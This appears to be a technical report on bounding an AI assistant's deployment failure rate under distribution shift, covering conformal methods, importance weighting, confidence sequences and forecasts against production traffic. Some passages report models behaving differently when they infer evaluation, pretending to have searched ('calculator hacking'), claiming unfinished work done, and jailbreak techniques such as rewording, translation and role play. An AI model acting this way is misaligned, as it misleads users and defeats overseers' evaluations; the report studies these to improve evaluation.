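### A guarantee for the running average

A weaker guarantee is possible because one missed prediction has little effect on an average over thousands. Fang shows that, with no assumption about the shift, a forecaster can keep the average of ν_1 to ν_t at or below α at every t simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

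The method builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. Their procedure widens the next range after a miss and narrows it after a success. This keeps the observed share of misses close to α in the long run, but the share can be above α early on. The observed misses can also be fewer than the miss probabilities would lead one to expect, simply by luck. Fang's procedure allows for both problems by working to a stricter budget. It sets the miss rate to aim for at time t + 1 as

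η = α + γ × (αt − S_t − m_t − B).

Here αt is the number of misses allowed so far and S_t is the number observed. The margin m_t comes from a confidence sequence and accounts for chance variation, B is a fixed reserve, and γ controls how quickly the procedure reacts. When η is zero or less, the procedure abstains by issuing an unbounded range.

The abstentions are unavoidable. A shift could come at any step and make a miss certain, so a procedure can safely issue a finite range only if one more full miss would keep the running average at or below α. Early on, a single full miss would push the average above α. With α at 5%, any procedure with this guarantee must therefore abstain at each of the first 19 steps with probability at least 1 − δ. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose running average error is guaranteed to stay at or below 1% would have to pass each of its first 99 questions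 to a human with probability at least 1 − δ.

Fang simulated 500 data streams of 10,000 steps each, with shifts after steps 4,000 and 7,000, and set both α and δ to 5%. Under ordinary conformal prediction, the running average of the true miss probability rose above 5% in every stream and reached about 8% after the shifts. Under adaptive conformal inference, it also exceeded 5% in almost every stream. Under Fang's best version, it stayed below 5% in all 500. That version abstained on 16% of the first 4,000 steps, mostly near the beginning, and on 3% of the later ones. Its finite ranges were only slightly wider than those of adaptive conformal inference.

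That is a good result for a forecaster who cares about the whole history. Someone who cares about recent performance would want a shorter window, but shorter windows lead to far more abstentions. With a window covering the most recent half of the stream, the procedure abstained on 46% of the first 4,000 steps and on less than 10% after that. With a fixed window of 500 steps, it abstained on 96% of all steps. A window of 500 allows only 25 misses, and the statistical margins alone use up more than that. So the procedure issues at most about 25 finite ranges per window and treats every one as a possible miss. The guarantee holds, and would hold even if all of those ranges were wrong, because an abstention counts as a success in the average.

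Test results alone are also not enough to apply the bound to a deployment, because the procedure receives the true outcome after every prediction and adjusts to it. A retailer could use a similar procedure only by grading the assistant's answers to real customers. The guarantee would then apply to the assistant together with its hand-over rule, which is a different system from the one tested.

### How many questions the assistant must hand over

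If the assistant can pass difficult questions to a human, the natural quantity to bound is the failure rate among the questions it answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies guarantees of this kind for conformal risk control, in which a system releases a language model's output only if the output's confidence score is above a threshold. The evaluator uses a sample of graded cases to set the threshold so that, with a stated probability, the average loss among released outputs is at most α. The guarantee assumes that the graded sample and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

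Kotte first works out how much the system must withhold. Suppose the overall failure rate would be μ if it answered everything, and let s be the share of questions it answers. The failure rate among answered questions may be at most α, and among withheld questions it can't be more than 1, so

μ ≤ αs + (1 − s).

Rearranging gives a minimum share of withheld questions:

1 − s ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

This is arithmetic, so it holds for every distribution and every scoring method, with or without a shift. If the largest possible loss is some M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the minimum goes up.

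The result is useful only if μ comes from the deployment distribution. In the lost-parcel example, the evaluator would measure a failure rate of 0.1% in testing, which is below the 1% target, and conclude that the assistant does not need to hand over any questions. In deployment the failure rate is 20%, so the assistant would have to hand over at least 19.2% of questions to meet the target, even if it could recognise its own mistakes perfectly.

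Kotte's experiments used open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. In 16 of the runs, the threshold was set on one dataset and tested on another, for example set on news articles and tested on social media. The risk among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16. An adaptive method that updated the threshold from feedback also missed the target in 14, at each of seven adjustment speeds. The new datasets were also very hard for the models, so these failures don't isolate the effect of shift. The overall risk on those datasets was between 40% and 84%, so by the formula above any successful method would have had to withhold between a third and four-fifths of the outputs. On a gentler shift within datasets, the adaptive method cut the share of violations from 60% to 4%.

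A second impossibility result in the paper is closer to Fang's. Suppose the shift is arbitrary and the system learns whether an output was right only if it released that output. Then no procedure that releases anything can guarantee that the average loss among its released outputs always stays below α. For the proof, an adversary makes the first released output wrong, and the average is immediately 100%. (Strictly, a procedure can escape if its chance of ever releasing anything is no more than the error allowance.)

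Kotte presents feedback on every case, including the withheld ones, as the solution, and describes a monitor that uses this feedback and met the target in all 16 runs. But the proof assumes only that the system decides whether to release an output before anyone knows whether it is right, which is still true with full feedback. For the monitor, Kotte proves a bound on the average risk over past cases that scored above a given threshold, whether or not the system released them. This guarantee is therefore also about a running average, and the next output could still be wrong.

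### Customer questions without grades

Grading is expensive, so a retailer may have thousands of logged customer questions and no record of which answers were wrong. The logs contain information about Q, so the evaluator knows more than in the two-world proof. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the logs alone are still not enough to determine the error rate on Q.

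The result is about classifiers, systems that assign each input to one of several classes. It assumes the evaluator knows exactly the full distribution of inputs and correct labels in testing, and the distribution of inputs in deployment. The evaluator does not know how the correct labels relate to the inputs in deployment, and this relationship may differ from the one in testing. Without assumptions about the classifier, the evaluator can determine its deployment accuracy if and only if the two known distributions, together with any assumptions about how deployment differs from testing, allow only one such relationship.

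The earlier refund example shows how this goes wrong even when the evaluator has narrowed the shift to two familiar kinds. Suppose the assistant grants a refund whenever the customer mentions a defect and refuses otherwise. In testing, a refund was due in half the cases. Customers mentioned a defect in 90% of the cases where a refund was due and in 30% of those where it wasn't, so 60% of all test messages mentioned a defect. In the deployment logs, 84% of messages do.

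One explanation is the label shift described earlier, in which a refund is due in 90% of cases after a product recall. Another is covariate shift, in which more customers have learned to mention a defect, but a refund is due for the same share of the messages that mention one.

| | Messages mentioning a defect | Refund due | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Deployment, if label shift | 84% | 90% | 12% |
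| Deployment, if covariate shift | 84% | 65% | 23% |

*Two deployments that produce the same ungraded logs.*

The two deployments produce identical logs, but the assistant has improved in one and got worse in the other. A method that gives the right answer under label shift gives the wrong one under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues prove the same result for a pair of bell-shaped distributions and conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Assuming either label shift or covariate shift would be enough to estimate accuracy if the evaluator could defend the assumption. Under covariate shift, every type of input that occurs in deployment must also have occurred in testing.

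Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works, called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the test error rate, then estimates the error rate in deployment as the share of deployment cases below the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. For the retailer's assistant, the estimate's accuracy would depend on whether the assistant has low confidence when it answers customers who have lost a parcel. If it does, the share of low-confidence answers would jump from about 0.1% to about 20%, and the evaluator would see the problem without grading any answers. If it gives wrong answers with high confidence, the estimate would hardly change. The evaluator cannot tell from the ungraded logs which is the case,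 so the method gives a useful estimate but no bound.

Results like these have a long history in domain adaptation, the study of how to train a model on one distribution for use on another. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant et al., 2020) lists two dozen groups of theoretical bounds on a model's error in the new setting. About two-thirds of them contain a term that users cannot estimate from the available data and have to assume is small. The survey also lists five impossibility results, all for learners without labelled data from the new distribution. Its entries for learners with such data are about how much they need.

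## Finding out how deployment differs from the evaluation

In the refund example, two explanations fitted the same ungraded logs, and the evaluator had to choose one to estimate the failure rate. That choice is easier to defend if the evaluator knows what else has changed. For example, the assumption that only the mix of customer questions has changed is wrong if the retailer has also given the live assistant a new refund tool. The evaluator should therefore compare P and Q item by item before choosing a transfer assumption.

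### Seven things to compare

The comparison has to cover everything that produces a test result, not only the questions. In the table below, the system prompt is the standing instructions that the retailer gives the assistant before each conversation. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how randomly the assistant chooses words.

| What may differ | Example | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
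| Users and requests | Test questions come from templates, while customers write in slang or in Spanish | A random sample of customers' messages, sorted by topic, language and type of customer in the same way as the test questions |
| Conversation length | Each test is one question, while customers ask six in a row | The number of messages and words in each conversation |
| System prompt and tools | The live assistant can issue refunds | Dated copies of the prompt and the list of tools, with logs of tool calls and errors |
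| Model version and sampling settings | The supplier replaces the model but keeps its name | The exact version and settings, stored with every answer |
| Scorer | Staff graded the tests, and a model grades live answers | A batch of answers that both have graded |
| Time of use | Testing took place in June, and the big sale is in November | The date of every test question and live question, with failures counted by month |
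| People's reactions | Customers learn which phrases get a refund | Reworded questions, complaints and requests for a human, tracked for the same customers over time |

Before launch there are no live records. The evaluator can use customers' past conversations with human staff, or logs from an earlier assistant, but people may write differently to a new chatbot. Testing can also change the assistant's behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and then behave differently.

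### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for drawing conclusions about deployment from tests that try to provoke harmful answers:

- statistical sufficiency: the test has enough cases to tell a real difference from chance
- distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment
- structural generalization: a model that passes would also cope with requests that differ from the ones in the test.

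The retailer's confidence sequence addresses only statistical sufficiency. Many public test suites can also meet that requirement if the failure rate to be ruled out is high enough. Kaur examined eight suites and found that seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate when no failures occur. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite.

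To check distributional validity, Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result, 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so even together they do not represent real use.

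These figures need some care because real queries cover many topics, so two picked at random may also have little in common. In addition, the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, while LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges this and says that, as far as she knows, there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

On structural generalization, Kaur relies on published attacks instead of new measurements. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. She recommends that evaluators report how consistently a model behaves across rewordings, and how much worse it does on new kinds of attack than on known ones. The retailer could start by asking each test question in several wordings. (In Kaur's paper the letters are the other way round, with Q for the test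 distribution and P for deployment.)

Real requests also differ from one group of users to another. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first message of each English conversation and built 192 pairs of prompt sets. The two sets came from different periods in 64 pairs, different groups of users in 56, and different places in 72. The user groups were based on how early people had started using the service and how often they used it.

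For each pair, they measured the similarity of the two sets with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text match. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. They then trained 81 small open models, each on one set of prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. Each model answered prompts from the other set in its pair, as did a model trained on data from the same source as those prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

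| Prompts differ by | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

*Results for models trained on one set of prompts and tested on another. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.*

The average loss rate of 73% measures lost comparisons, not failures. A model could lose 88% of its comparisons and still give an acceptable answer every time, so the retailer cannot use these figures to estimate how far r_Q is from r_P.

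An evaluator can use similarity scores to detect that requests have changed, but not to measure how much harm the change does. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high between groups. One likely reason is that the two models in each time comparison had training data from overlapping months.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of representative prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. This suggests the retailer should compare logs separately for new and regular customers, because an overall average could hide a difference between them.

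### How evaluations go out of date

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly test results become less useful. They tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, including patents, legal citations, medical abstracts and reports of software flaws. The models stayed the same, so changes in a model's score from year to year came from the questions.

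When each model's accuracy on questions from one year was used to predict its accuracy on questions from a later year, the errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew most. Newer kinds of test go out of date too. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, predicting the next month's score from a twelve-month-old score gave more than twice the error of predicting it from a one-month-old score.

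An older test can underestimate or overestimate how well a model does on newer material. Thomas and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and found that both did better on later news articles than on earlier ones but worse on later scientific citations.

Most benchmarks combine questions from all years into one score. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average prediction error by about a third, and using only the latest month's reduced it by about a fifth. On monthly data, forecasting methods that use the whole history of scores reduced the error further.

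Better forecasts also helped with choosing between models. With yearly data, they roughly halved the share of choices in which the chosen model was more than two percentage points less accurate than the best available. With monthly data, the latest score alone predicted accuracy better but did not lead to better choices, because much of the error it removed was common to all the models and did not affect their ranking. A more sophisticated forecaster, Chronos-2, did improve the monthly choices.

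The retailer can apply this by recording the date of every test question and grouping failures by month. A recent result is likely to be a better estimate of next month's failure rate than an older one, but none of these forecasts comes with a limit on how wrong it can be.

### Prompts, settings and scoring

An AI system can have different failure rates on the same questions if its system prompt changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which additions to the prompt had different effects on how well models kept to a strict data format, cited their sources and followed instructions. A sentence that the retailer adds to the system prompt to fix one problem may therefore cause another, so the evaluator needs to know when the retailer added it.

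*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) showed that the temperature setting matters too. The paper also compared several definitions of failure, using 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model. One open model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Another, Gemma, almost never did, but it failed to refuse in 14.1%. The comparison between them therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. If the retailer's test scorer ignores unreadable answers and the live scorer counts them as failures, the failure rate will appear to rise at launch even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

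It also matters whether the evaluator counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the model answered each prompt five times, making 1,640 responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If a single harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses.

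### Forecasts compared with production traffic

The most direct evidence comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who measured failure rates both before and after release. To forecast how a new model would behave in ChatGPT, they took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

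Williams and colleagues compared these simulations with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 and the existing test did so in 7.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate. They were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, which would matter to a retailer with a 1% limit, because the real rate could be 1.05% when the forecast was 0.6%. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed substantially.

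The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. Since the conversations matched those in deployment, any remaining difference from the real failure rate came from the test environment, such as tools that worked differently. To isolate the effect of the conversations, they compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to its predecessor's conversations in the same environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, so an evaluator who compared only the users' messages would have missed the bigger problem. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining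 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are hard to reproduce because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as whether a customer's parcel has arrived. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools and a second model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. The second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, once the first model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

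The evidence has limits for a business like the retailer. It covers only OpenAI's own models, and the ChatGPT data leaves out enterprise customers and companies that build products on those models. Because the same grader checks replies before and after release, a kind of failure it always misses would not show up as a forecasting error. OpenAI still says it has used the method to find blind spots in its other evaluations and to inform deployment decisions.

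Outside evaluators don't have access to these private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were two to three years older than the traffic they wanted to predict. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but much too rough to show that a rate is below 1% when the forecast is 0.5%.

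The forecasts were worst for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. The size of that figure is doubtful, because they also report an average error of a factor of 3.6 for a group of eight kinds of failure that includes all six, so the two numbers must come from different calculations. It makes sense that the errors were larger for these six, though, because about 67% of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages. Such short conversations provide little evidence about problems that develop over a long task.

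Sheahan and Carroll also hid the models' written reasoning from the grader, since outside evaluators usually can't see it. The average error for the group of eight rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for answers in which a model concealed its uncertainty. Limiting what a grader can see may therefore greatly affect one failure rate even if it barely affects most others.

### Users who adapt and systems that learn

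There is less evidence about how people react to a system. Williams and colleagues simulate a new model's replies to existing conversations, but the user's messages in those conversations were responses to the old model. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in their early experiments, but that result does not cover changes in behaviour that build up over weeks.

Suppose the retailer's customers discover that the words "arrived damaged" bring an immediate refund. The news spreads, and more people use the phrase whether or not it is true. Launching the assistant has changed Q, so conversations from before the launch could not have included the change. The evaluator would have to track the same customers over time and check for changes in their wording, their claims or their requests to speak to a human as they get used to the assistant.

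The assistant can also change in response to its users. In most current language models, users' conversations do not alter the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems that would update their weights during use, a process called continual learning. After six months, such a system would no longer be the one the evaluator tested.

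This can cause harm even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a model learns from whether users are satisfied, and most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate request. The model may gradually learn to give in whenever somebody objects. The retailer's assistant could come to approve any refund a customer argues for, including those its original tests showed it would refuse.

A system that retrieves past conversations or documents keeps the same weights, and the retailer can delete a bad document. The evaluator still has to record what the system retrieves, because that text becomes part of the input and can change the answer.

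The article suggests keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned and limiting how far it may drift from its tested state before it is evaluated again. It acknowledges that none of these measures is fully developed. A limit on changes to the weights, for instance, would limit the failure rate only if someone could show how the two are related. If the system is tested repeatedly, it may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. The article presents an argument, not measurements, and notes that continual learning at scale has not yet reached the most advanced models.

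### Past shifts and the next one

If the evaluator cannot predict the next shift, one option is to make the system cautious. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* on models that choose from a list of options, for example to direct a customer's message to the right department. As in Kotte's experiments, the model answers only if a score passes a threshold set on graded cases. They certified a threshold when a 90% upper bound on the error rate among answered cases was below their target. Their main target was 10%.

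The certificate does not cover unseen shifts, so experiments measured how often the error rate exceeded the target when the cases changed. The nine shifted sets included banking questions with 77 possible answers, cases with changes in how often each answer was correct, and lists with reordered or reworded options. Three training runs per set gave 27 tests for each of two models.

With a threshold on the model's own highest probability, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests for the smaller model and in 5 for the larger one. Saeed and colleagues' proposed method reduced this to 4 tests for the smaller model but increased it to 6 for the larger. The best threshold rule certified one threshold on familiar cases and another on two kinds of shifted data, then always applied the stricter of the two. With this rule, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 3 tests for the smaller model and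 2 for the larger, and the models answered about 33% and 53% of the shifted cases, respectively. Saeed and colleagues noticed this rule only after analysing the results, so they say the finding needs confirmation.

The rule's record doesn't mean it has a 7% to 11% chance of failing on the next shift, because the 27 tests share many of the same items and the nine sets weren't a random sample of all the shifts a system might meet. The count also leaves out a tenth set, in which the correct option was removed from every list so that any answer was wrong. The proposed method still answered about 60% of the cases in that set. A retailer would face the same situation if customers started asking about a service that none of its departments handled.

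The production forecasts have the same weakness. Their average error was a factor of 1.75, but one was wrong by a factor of 21. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the error for the next release will be no larger than the largest error in the three releases that Williams and colleagues forecast. Even if all four releases were exchangeable, the new one would have a one in four chance of producing the largest error. It would take 19 past releases to reduce that chance to 5%. And if the next release came with a new tool, it would not be exchangeable with the earlier ones, so even 19 good forecasts would put no limit on its error.

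## When deployment has a different mix of the same cases

Because past shifts do not limit the next one, a bound on r_Q needs an assumption about what stays the same. The most common assumption is covariate shift, in which only the mix of questions changes. If that is true and the evaluator knows the new proportions, adjusting the results from P to Q takes only arithmetic.

Software engineers have long planned tests around such proportions. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) describes how to draw up an operational profile, which is a list of the tasks people will use a system for, with the probability of each. In the partial profile that Musa (1999) gives for a telephone product, answered voice calls for customers without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational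 Profile*, Bishop (2002) writes that one of the main problems with reliability testing is that each result is specific to one profile.

Weighting can convert a result from one mix of cases to another. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes two testers of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tests mostly on cats and measures 94% accuracy, while the other tests mostly on dogs and measures 86%. If they weighted their cat and dog results to match Germany's mix of about three dogs to four cats, both would get 90.7%.

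### The weighting identity

Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on a question of type x, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of that type in evaluation and deployment. The deployment failure rate is

r_Q = sum over x of Q(x) × f(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) gives

r_Q = sum over x of P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × f(x).

The fraction in brackets is the density ratio, or importance weight, w(x). The second line is an average over P, so the evaluator can estimate it from test results by counting each failure w(x) times instead of once. In this report's first example, order-tracking questions fell from 90% of cases to 60%, so their weight is 2/3, and billing disputes rose from 10% to 40%, so their weight is 4. With failure rates of 0.5% and 3%, the weighted average is 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4 × 3% = 1.5%, which equals r_Q.

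The identity holds under three conditions:

- The failure rate f(x) is the same in evaluation and deployment.
- Every type of question that occurs in deployment can also occur in evaluation. Statisticians call this overlap. Without it, some P(x) is zero and the fraction has no value.
- The evaluator knows the weights.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a more general form of the identity, in which the weight may depend on the outcome as well as the input. This form does not need the first condition, but it is little use to the retailer, because the evaluator would have to know how much more likely failures are in deployment before calculating how likely they are there. The weight depends only on the input if the outcome for a given input keeps the same distribution, as *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) notes.

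### Three types of question

Suppose the evaluator runs a new test and reports three strata separately.

| Stratum | Share of P | Share of Q | Weight | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.2% |
| Refunds | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 1% |
| Billing disputes | 1% | 20% | 20 | 8% |

For the evaluation mix, the combined bound is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 8% = 0.35%. For the deployment mix, it is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 1.92%, almost twice the retailer's limit. Billing disputes contribute 1.6 percentage points of that. If the mix is unknown, the bound is 8%, because every customer might bring a billing dispute.

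Partial knowledge of the mix can be enough. If refunds stay at 20% of questions, the combined bound is below 1% as long as billing disputes make up less than about 8.2%. The retailer may be able to justify the assumption that billing disputes stay below that limit without knowing their exact share.

The three bounds must share the 5% error allowance. If each were a separate 95% bound, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The simplest fix is to give each stratum a third of the allowance, or 1.67%, so a gambler must turn one unit into 60 instead of 20. With no failures, the evaluator then needs 2,046 order-tracking questions, 408 refunds and 50 billing disputes to obtain the bounds in the table.

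### What the weights cost

An evaluator who tested before learning the deployment mix may have 10,000 results from P. Only about 100 of them are billing disputes, and those 100 have to represent a fifth of all deployment. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of tests divided by the average squared weight under P. Here that average is

0.9 × 0.67² + 0.09 × 2.2² + 0.01 × 20² ≈ 4.84,

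using unrounded weights, so the 10,000 tests are worth about 2,060. If failures are rare and equally common in every stratum, the weighted estimate is about as precise as a plain average over 2,060 cases from Q. If all the failures are billing disputes, each one counts 20 times and the 10,000 tests are worth only 500.

A formula for tests without failures also gives the figure of 500. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived it in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. They note that the UK regulator required independent checks on the shutdown software at the Sizewell B power station, including 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand. The standard calculation behind such claims assumes that the tests contain each kind of emergency in the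 same proportions as real operation.

To remove that assumption, Bishop and Povyakalo ask which combinations of failure rates could plausibly have produced no failures. Let n_i be the number of tests in stratum i and q_i its failure rate. At 95% confidence, the results leave open every combination for which

n_1 q_1 + n_2 q_2 + … ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0.

This works like a budget of 3.0 expected failures. An adversary who wants the highest deployment failure rate would spend it all on the stratum where the fewest tests represent the largest share of deployment. If p_i is the deployment share of stratum i, the bound is therefore

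3.0 × the largest value of p_i/n_i.

Suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 tests in the evaluation proportions and sees no failures. The largest value is 0.2/100, for billing disputes, so the bound is 0.6%. If deployment had matched the evaluation, the bound would have been 0.03%, which is 20 times lower, and 500 failure-free tests would have been enough for a bound of 0.6%.

The formula gives a tighter bound than adding separate bounds because it does not divide the error allowance between strata. With the 2,046, 408 and 50 failure-free cases above, it gives 1.2% for the deployment mix instead of 1.92%. Bishop and Povyakalo present it for a fixed plan, but it also remains valid under early stopping, because it counts as plausible every combination of failure rates that a gambler betting on no failures has not yet rejected. A failure leaves that gambler with nothing to bet, so later cases cannot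 tighten the bound.

Bishop and Povyakalo also show that an evaluator can protect a bound in advance with relatively few extra tests. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests cover five classes of emergency, one of which has only six tests, and the 95% bound is 0.1%. If that class makes up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class beforehand would have kept it to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, a 50% increase in testing, would have kept it at 0.1% as long as no class's share rose by more than ten percentage points.

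### When nobody knows the mix

If the retailer sorts questions into ten strata and knows nothing about how often each will occur, every stratum must have a failure rate below 1%. One way to show this is to run 299 tests in each, 2,990 in all, and make the claim only if none fails. The error allowance does not have to be divided among the strata, because any stratum with a failure rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing all its tests, whatever happens in the others.

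That plan gives bounds only if none of the ten strata shows a failure. If one does, the evaluator will want to report bounds for the other nine, but doing so raises the error rate. With all ten failure rates at exactly 1%, the chance that at least one stratum passes and gets a false bound is about 40%. To report each stratum on its own results, the evaluator gives each a tenth of the 5% error allowance, or 0.5%. Each stratum then needs 528 failure-free tests, or 5,280 in all, compared with 299 when the tests follow the deployment mix.

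Even rough knowledge of the mix greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If the retailer can show that no stratum will exceed 20% of questions, then by Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 60 failure-free tests in each stratum (600 in total) are enough for an all-or-nothing claim.

### Weighted bounds that survive early stopping

The weighting identity fits directly into the betting game. To test whether r_Q is m or more, the evaluator replaces each result B_t with its weighted value, so the multiplier for case t becomes

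1 + λ_t × (w_t B_t − m).

The average of w_t B_t under P is r_Q. If r_Q is at least m, a gambler who bets on fewer failures cannot expect to gain, and Ville's inequality applies as before.

The stakes have to be smaller, however, because a failed billing dispute counts 20 times and the gambler's wealth must not go negative. With m at 1%, the size of λ_t can be at most 1/19.99, so a success multiplies the wealth by only about 1.0005. The wealth then needs 5,990 cases without a failure to reach 20, about 20 times the earlier 299.

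*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, by Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, develops a more flexible version for systems that choose an action for each person, such as a treatment for a patient. Off-policy inference uses data collected under one rule for choosing actions to estimate the results of another. For the retailer, the "action" is the type of question, the first rule is the test mix and the second is the deployment mix.

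The confidence sequences remain valid when the evaluator changes the test mix in response to earlier results. If billing disputes seem to be the main problem after the first 1,000 tests, the evaluator can raise their share of later tests from 1% to 20%, which lowers the weight of each dispute from 20 to 1. The evaluator must choose the new share before drawing the next case, and every type of case that occurs in deployment must still have some chance of being drawn.

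The confidence sequences also don't require an upper limit on the weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most of the weights for that treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000. An interval whose width scales with the largest weight would be much wider than one that adapts to how much the weighted results vary.

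To avoid the limit, they compute an upper bound on failures by weighting the successes. A weighted success can be very large but never negative, so a gambler who bets on more successes cannot go into debt. This method can be extremely slow when failures are rare. Even if the retailer's assistant never fails, a success counts as 0.67 on an order-tracking question and 20 on a billing dispute, and the gambler cannot tell this variation from real differences in performance. With the best constant bet, the gambler would need more than 200,000 cases on average to reach a wealth of 20.

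Predicting each outcome removes most of this noise. The evaluator subtracts the predicted result from the actual one before weighting, then adds back the average prediction over the deployment mix. If the prediction is always "success", each success scores 1, whatever the type of question. With the method's settings chosen for weights up to 20, the test then needs about 6,300 failure-free cases. Bad predictions loosen the bound but don't invalidate it, provided they use only past data. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, predictions narrowed the interval in large samples but could widen it in small ones.

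*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) does something similar for systems with an adjustable threshold, such as the hand-over rules described earlier. An ordinary conformal threshold meets its target only on average over many possible samples of graded cases. For prediction ranges set from 500 cases with a target miss rate of 10%, the paper calculates a 48% chance that a given sample leads to a miss rate above 10%. Its method keeps the risk below the target at every sample size at once, with a stated probability. When deployment differs from the graded sample, the method weights the losses and lowers the target by a safety margin, which grows with the sum of the squared weights.

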